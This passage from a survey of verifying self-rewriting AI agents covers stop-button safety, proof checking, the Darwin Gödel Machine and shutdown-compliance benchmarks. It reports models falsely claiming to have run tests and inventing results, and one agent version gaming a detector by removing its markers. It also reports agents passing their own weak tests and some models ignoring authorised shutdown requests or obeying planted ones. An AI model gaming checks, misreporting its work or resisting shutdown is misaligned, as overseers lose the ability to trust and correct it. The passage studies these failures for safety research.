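### Rejecting what the rule cannot verify

These theorems show that no rule can give the right answer about every program, but they do not show that safe self-modification is impossible. An acceptance rule may reject every program it cannot verify. A rule that requires proof will reject some safe programs, but it will never accept an unsafe one if its axioms are true. Designers can also use only programs written to be verified. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the kinds of agents they build. That may be a fair prediction about the market, but anyone who wants to adopt the restriction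 still can.

Automatic certification can last for a system that keeps changing, if the system is designed to be checked. For example, a controller with a fixed stop handler that rewrites cannot change can keep revising its cutting schedule, and every version will provably obey the stop button. Gumbau Mezquita is more pessimistic, concluding that automatic certification can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every safe system that modifies itself, whether its next change will keep it safe. That theorem is about arbitrary systems, so it does not rule out certifying one designed to be checked.

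Moser and colleagues show that a rule requiring proof misses infinitely many improvements for the simple score in Theorem 1. A computer could list everything the rule would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. It could not list all the true improvements, because in some cases the old program scores 0 only by running forever, and no general method can confirm that. The rule must therefore miss some improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a designer could complete the list by adding them by hand, which is impossible because no computer can produce the complete list.

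The same argument applies to the stop constraint. No computer can list all the controllers that obey the button at every step, so infinitely many safe controllers have no proof of safety in any given sound theory.

For the saw, however, requiring a proof of safety may exclude almost nothing useful. Any controller can be given a fixed guard that cuts the motor's power after a button press. If the controller was already safe, the guard never changes what the motor does, so the combined program cuts exactly the same planks. It also has a short proof of safety, because the proof concerns only the guard. Every safe controller without a proof therefore has an equivalent that can be proved safe, and the only overhead is running the guard. A guard can't guarantee more planks in the same way, because it only blocks forbidden actions and doesn't improve the controller's plan. This is another reason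 to require proof only for the constraint and to rely on forecasts or tests for output.

Restricting which parts of the code may change can limit an agent much more. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured this with a symbolic repair agent that edits a small program. The program has eight inputs and seven logic gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. An agent that may change only the four gates next to the inputs can produce 81 different functions. One that may change all seven can produce 2,187, so the restriction excludes 96 per cent of them.

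Better search did not reduce this loss. With all seven gates open to change, an agent that learned from its failed attempts needed about 10 checks on average to find the right program, compared with 1,094 for one that tried candidates blindly, yet both could reach the same 2,187 functions. Lu also proved that, under the narrower permission, no search method can reach the function that is true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are. The percentage depends on the toy task, and nothing made the excluded programs unsafe. Designers would do better to limit how an agent can change its safeguards than to limit its changes in general.

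### A language in which every check finishes

Another response is to write specifications in a language so limited that a checker can always reach an answer. *Guarded Successor* (Asor, 2024) describes such a logic, which underlies the Tau programming language. A specification relates the present outputs to the present inputs and to the inputs and outputs of a fixed number of earlier steps. The specification for the saw would be "at every step, if the button was down one step ago, the motor is off now". Programmers write only the specification, and the software in *tau-lang*, IDNI's public code repository, chooses a program that satisfies it.

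The checker has to decide whether some program could satisfy the specification forever, whatever inputs arrive. It works as follows.

1. It writes a formula for the condition that suitable outputs exist for one step, whatever the input.
2. It extends the formula to two steps, then three, and so on. Each formula is at least as strict as the one before.
3. It stops when a formula has the same meaning as the previous one. That formula then covers all future steps.

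The process always ends because, with a fixed set of variables and constants, this logic has only finitely many formulas that differ in meaning.

The same method decides whether every program that satisfies one specification also satisfies another. The inputs can also be specifications in the same language, so a controller can receive an update as an input and reject it unless every program that satisfies the update also obeys the button. As with any acceptance rule, the designers would have to require the same check on later updates.

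Asor's logic avoids the limits set by Rice and Kleene because it cannot express every program. A specification can refer to another's meaning but not to its text, and specifications with the same meaning count as identical. The logic therefore cannot express Kleene's kind of program, which runs the acceptance rule on its own text.

In exchange, the language gives up a lot. It combines values with operations like "and", "or" and "not", not with ordinary arithmetic, so it is poorly suited to forecasting planks. Checking may also take impossibly long. With n variables and k constants, Asor's upper bound on the number of different formulas is

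2^(2^(k·2ⁿ)).

With one constant, the bound is 65,536 for two variables and about 10⁷⁷ for three, though many specifications may need far fewer steps. A fixed guard with an ordinary proof can protect the stop button without these results, so Asor goes too far in calling them necessary for any meaningful design of safe AI. Their advantage is that every update gets a definite answer, whereas a search for a proof may never end.

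### What a proof costs now

Until recently, the work of writing proofs was a bigger obstacle to verification than any theorem. The usual example is seL4, an operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, people could not keep up with verifying an agent that rewrote itself every day.

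Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the length of the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions as about 600,000 lines.

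The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, while Claude's proofs mostly show that programs do not crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux. Even so, Claude found hundreds of bugs through this work that years of automated testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

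Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models especially well, because a small, verified checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again. A controller could therefore use an untrusted model to write proofs about its own rewrites. This would reduce the number of good programs that an acceptance rule rejects only because nobody had time to write a proof, but the rule would still reject programs for which no proof exists.

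### The right formula

Kleppmann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty will move to writing the right specification. For example, OpenNET reports that the library project's team automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, which is why most of the specifications require only that the program does not crash. A library that unpacked every file incorrectly could satisfy such a specification. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. This result is much more useful, but it was possible only because the standard already existed. No comparable document defines what it means for an agent to remain open to correction.

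Even the saw's simple formula leaves out the blade. It requires the motor to be off one step after a press, but a heavy blade can keep spinning for several seconds after the motor stops. A worker who reaches for a plank in that time could be badly hurt, even though every proof about the motor is correct.

This kind of omission can become more dangerous when a capable search chooses among the programs that an acceptance rule permits. Suppose the saw has a brake that the formula doesn't cover. A new controller that leaves the brake off can start the next cut sooner, because the blade is still turning. It cuts more planks and satisfies the formula, so the search will select it over a controller that stops the blade.

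Designers can look for such mistakes before they rely on a formula. They can list the accidents they want to prevent and check that the formula excludes each one. They can also use a program to generate behaviour that the formula permits, which might include a run with the motor off and the blade at full speed. But someone has to think of the accident or recognise it in the example. Some mistakes will appear only once the machine is in use, so the operators need a way to change the formula. The acceptance rule must not block that change, and the controller must have no reason to obstruct it.

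## Agents that rewrite their own code today

Most of today's self-rewriting agents rely on tests instead of proofs. An agent changes its program, the new version attempts a set of tasks, and its score determines what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, which includes its instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Changing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo than retraining the model, and the systems below change only the scaffold.

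### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known example, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), drops the original Gödel machine's requirement of proof that each change helps, on the grounds that such proof is impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool, for instance, might help the agent in one setup but confuse it in another.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, made of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has three steps:

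1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers with few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts some programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and the more promising agents go on to longer tests.

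A low score therefore makes a version a less likely parent but doesn't exclude it. This helped the search, since the best agent on one benchmark had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. On the saw, the same rule would keep a controller that ignores the stop button, as long as the controller could still edit code. Keeping it in an archive is harmless, but somebody has to choose more strictly before installing a version on the saw.

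After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had added finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Most of the improvement did not depend on the particular model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

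Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the researchers kept only the latest working version, and one bad rewrite made later improvements harder.

The agents could not change the archive or the way the system picked parents. They ran in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and the researchers monitored them and kept a record of every change. Zhang and colleagues found no malicious behaviour, although their released code carries a warning that programs written by the model may act destructively. With these safeguards, people can stop a run or return to an earlier version without the agent's cooperation. But the experiment gives little evidence about what an agent would do if it could prevent people from taking those steps.

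### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The model in these agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run a test, and even made up the results. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored each version with an automatic detector. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to. The researchers caught this because they had a record of the changes.

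The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that such tricks were more frequent when the agents could see it. But even with the code hidden, the agents could still alter what the detector measured. The saw could fail in the same way if its safety score counted the button presses that the controller logged and then ignored, because a controller that logged no presses would score perfectly. A reliable test would need its own wires to the button and the motor.

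### Faster searches and moving standards

Later systems have mostly improved the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how well their descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent compare its results on two tasks, or study how a version from another line of descent handled the same task. With a fixed open-weight model, this method raised the success rate from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on 60 Polyglot tasks, and from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The agents ran in containers with no network access. Liu and colleagues warn that the method does not guarantee a correct edit, and that a bad edit can persist in descendants.

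Other systems open more of the process to change. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents make the self-modification procedure editable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. That may suit an open-ended search, but a higher score may reflect a different test instead of a better agent. Operators testing whether an agent obeys a stop button need the test to stay the same unless they change it.

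### When the agent writes its own tests

In many working systems the agent also maintains the tests, because people can't write a new specification after every edit. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied this arrangement by asking seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and its tests. The researchers also scored the programs on hidden games with slightly different dynamics, and never showed the models those results.

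In all 35 combinations of model and game, the agent gave its own final program a score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of these programs played worse than random moves. In Seaquest, GPT-5.5 gave its program 1.00, but the program scored 0 in the hidden games, compared with about 68 for random play. Some agents never found a good strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it, even though their tests kept passing.

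Stricter rules for the agent's own tests did not reliably help. In the game Breakout, Guo and colleagues tried allowing only changes that made the tests stronger, and separately tried requiring each program to beat a trivial one. Each rule gave worse results than no protection for four of six models.

They explain the difficulty with an inequality. Let α be the chance that a rule rejects a good rewrite and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. If the rule uses only evidence the agent can see, then

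α + β ≥ 1 − D,

where D measures how differently that evidence turns out for good and harmful rewrites, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (always distinguishable). Suppose the saw's controller writes tests that press the button only at even-numbered steps. A correct stop handler and one that reads the button only at even steps will both pass every test, so D is 0. A rule that accepts all the correct handlers must then accept all the faulty ones too.

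Guo and colleagues propose a sealed outside test as a remedy. It compares each new program with the current one on hidden games, and the agent learns only whether the change was accepted. After a clear decline, the system restores both the old program and the old tests. In Breakout, all six models had better average results with the sealed test than with no protection. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers showed the agents the test scores, results were worse for five models and unchanged for one.

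Part of the gain probably comes from restoring old versions, regardless of who writes the test. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, unprotected agents averaged 7.7 points. Agents whose own tests decided when to keep the old version averaged 13.9, and the sealed test raised this only to 15.4. The main Breakout results favour the sealed test more strongly, but they come from three runs per model, the runs varied widely, and the number of proposals was not controlled.

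The sealed test compares each program only with the one before it and allows a small decline each time. If the saw's operators allowed a 5 per cent decline, 14 successive rewrites could halve the score without any being rejected. To prevent this for the stop button, the operators would have to allow no decline in its score or compare every version with the first.

### Protecting what already worked

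A rewrite can also fix one fault and cause another. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. Their agents do not edit code, but write rules for their own future behaviour after a failure. A separate program, the gate, then replays up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases, which are recorded sessions where the agent had done well by some measure. With every score between 0 and 1, the gate keeps a rule only if

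- the score that prompted the rule improves by at least 0.05 in one of the failures, and
- no score in any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

Across 16 runs with four models, the gate rejected 383 rules after replay. Of these, 211 (55 per cent) had repaired the original failure but damaged a protected case. They made up about a quarter of all the rules tested by replay. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211.

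In all 16 comparisons, the agents completed slightly more of their tasks with this system than without it, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the gate.

The gate can miss damage because it replays only a few cases. Suppose one in a hundred of the saw's recorded sessions contains a press at an odd-numbered step. If the gate replays two protected sessions chosen at random, it has about a 2 per cent chance of catching the handler that reads only even steps. The operators could fix this by having the gate replay every recorded press each time.

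Where replay was impossible, the gate evaluated a new rule over the next three sessions instead and did not check whether earlier successes still held. It rejected nothing in the four runs on one benchmark that allowed no replay. The new rule is in force during this trial, so a saw tested this way would run the unproven stop handler while people worked beside it.

Rules that pass their tests individually can still make an agent worse when combined. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last, and the agent went from performing slightly better than the unmodified agent to slightly worse. Every rule the gate had promoted had passed its own test, and the system also replayed its stored cases with all the active rules together. Neither check prevented the decline, which was small and spread over many tasks.

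### A guarantee about averages

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when test results justify a rewrite. They score each task between 0 and 1 and separate the tasks the current agent fails from those it handles well. Let Z be its failure rate, λ the least that a rewrite adds to the overall average through the failed tasks, and δ the largest average change, up or down, on the others. The overall gain is then at least

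λ − (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose the saw's controller fails on 20 per cent of its jobs. If a rewrite's gains on those jobs add 0.06 to the overall score, and scores on the other 80 per cent change by at most 0.05 on average, the overall score rises by at least 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02.

The acceptance rule estimates these quantities from a sample of tasks and adopts a rewrite only if the guaranteed gain is still positive after allowing for sampling error. This keeps the chance of adopting a rewrite that falls short of its guaranteed gain below a chosen limit. If the limits for all the steps add up to 1 per cent, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that all the guaranteed gains hold and accumulate.

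The rule that provides this guarantee also rejects many rewrites that appear good enough. In a trial on data-science problems, the agent generated 288 rewrites and the rule accepted only two. Later, more careful tests suggested that between 26 and 39 per cent were good enough, depending on how the agent had generated them. Improvements also become harder to confirm as the agent approaches a perfect score, because the remaining gains are small compared with the sampling error.

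For a stop button, the larger problem is that the theorem's guarantee covers only an average. Suppose someone presses the button in 1 per cent of jobs, and the present controller always obeys. A rewrite that ignores every press could lower the score on those jobs from 1 to 0, but the average change on successful jobs would be only about 0.01, below the limit of 0.05. The rule would accept this rewrite if it cut enough extra planks elsewhere. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter condition that protects any group of tasks above a certain size, but protecting a group as small as 1 per cent takes about 100 times as many test tasks in the worst case.

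The theorem also assumes that the tasks people bring do not depend on the agent. A controller that bolts a shutter over its button violates this assumption, because people can no longer press it. A test that replays old presses electronically would not detect the violation, because the controller would still obey every replayed press.

### What lies within the agent's reach

| System | What stays fixed | What may change | Can the agent change the acceptance rule? |
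|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model, archive upkeep, choice of parents | The agent's code | No, but one version altered what a detector measured |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Language model, tests, search procedure | The agent's scaffold | No |
| Guo and colleagues, own tests | Language model | The playing program and its tests | Yes, by changing the tests |
| Guo and colleagues, sealed test | Language model, hidden test | The playing program and its tests | No |
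| Tayebati and colleagues | Language model, gate, recorded cases | The agent's written rules | No, if it does not try to get round the gate |
| Cai and colleagues | Language model, scoring, mix of tasks | Prompts, code, tools and control logic | No, by assumption |

Keeping the rule outside the agent also makes correction easier. A gate that protects plank output will reject the goal that counts noise, but the saw's operators control the gate, so they can change what it measures before they introduce the new goal. They could not make such a change to a Gödel machine that had already locked its maintenance port.

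### Do current models stop when told?

None of these experiments measured whether an agent still accepts shutdown after rewriting itself. Researchers study shutdown separately, usually in agents that are not rewriting themselves. *ShutdownMod* inserts a request to stop into a recorded task and notes the model's response. It covers seven models, three sets of software tasks and 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

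In the main trials, the model could use a signature to check whether the request came from its authorised operator. The table gives the rates on Terminal-Bench with and without this check. The last column shows how many of 32 false requests, planted in files or data, wrongly made the model stop when it had no signature check.

| Model | Did not comply, with check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
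|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A signature check does not guarantee that a model will shut down, since some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on. With the check, Fable 5 went from 0 to 23 per cent, although the researchers had changed only the instructions and software around the model. A self-editing agent can make changes of this kind, so its response to a shutdown request can change even if its language model is frozen.

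These evaluations test one model at one point in time, in a human-written scaffold, so they do not show whether an agent still complies after rewriting its own code. They also begin only when a request arrives, so an agent that prevented its operators from ever making a request would get a perfect score.

A designer could use such trials as protected cases and repeat them after every rewrite. Four of the models complied in all 3,000 of their trials on the developer sessions. If those trials were independent, the failure rate would be below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But they came from only 50 sessions, so the evidence is weaker, and the designer would have to collect it again after a rewrite.
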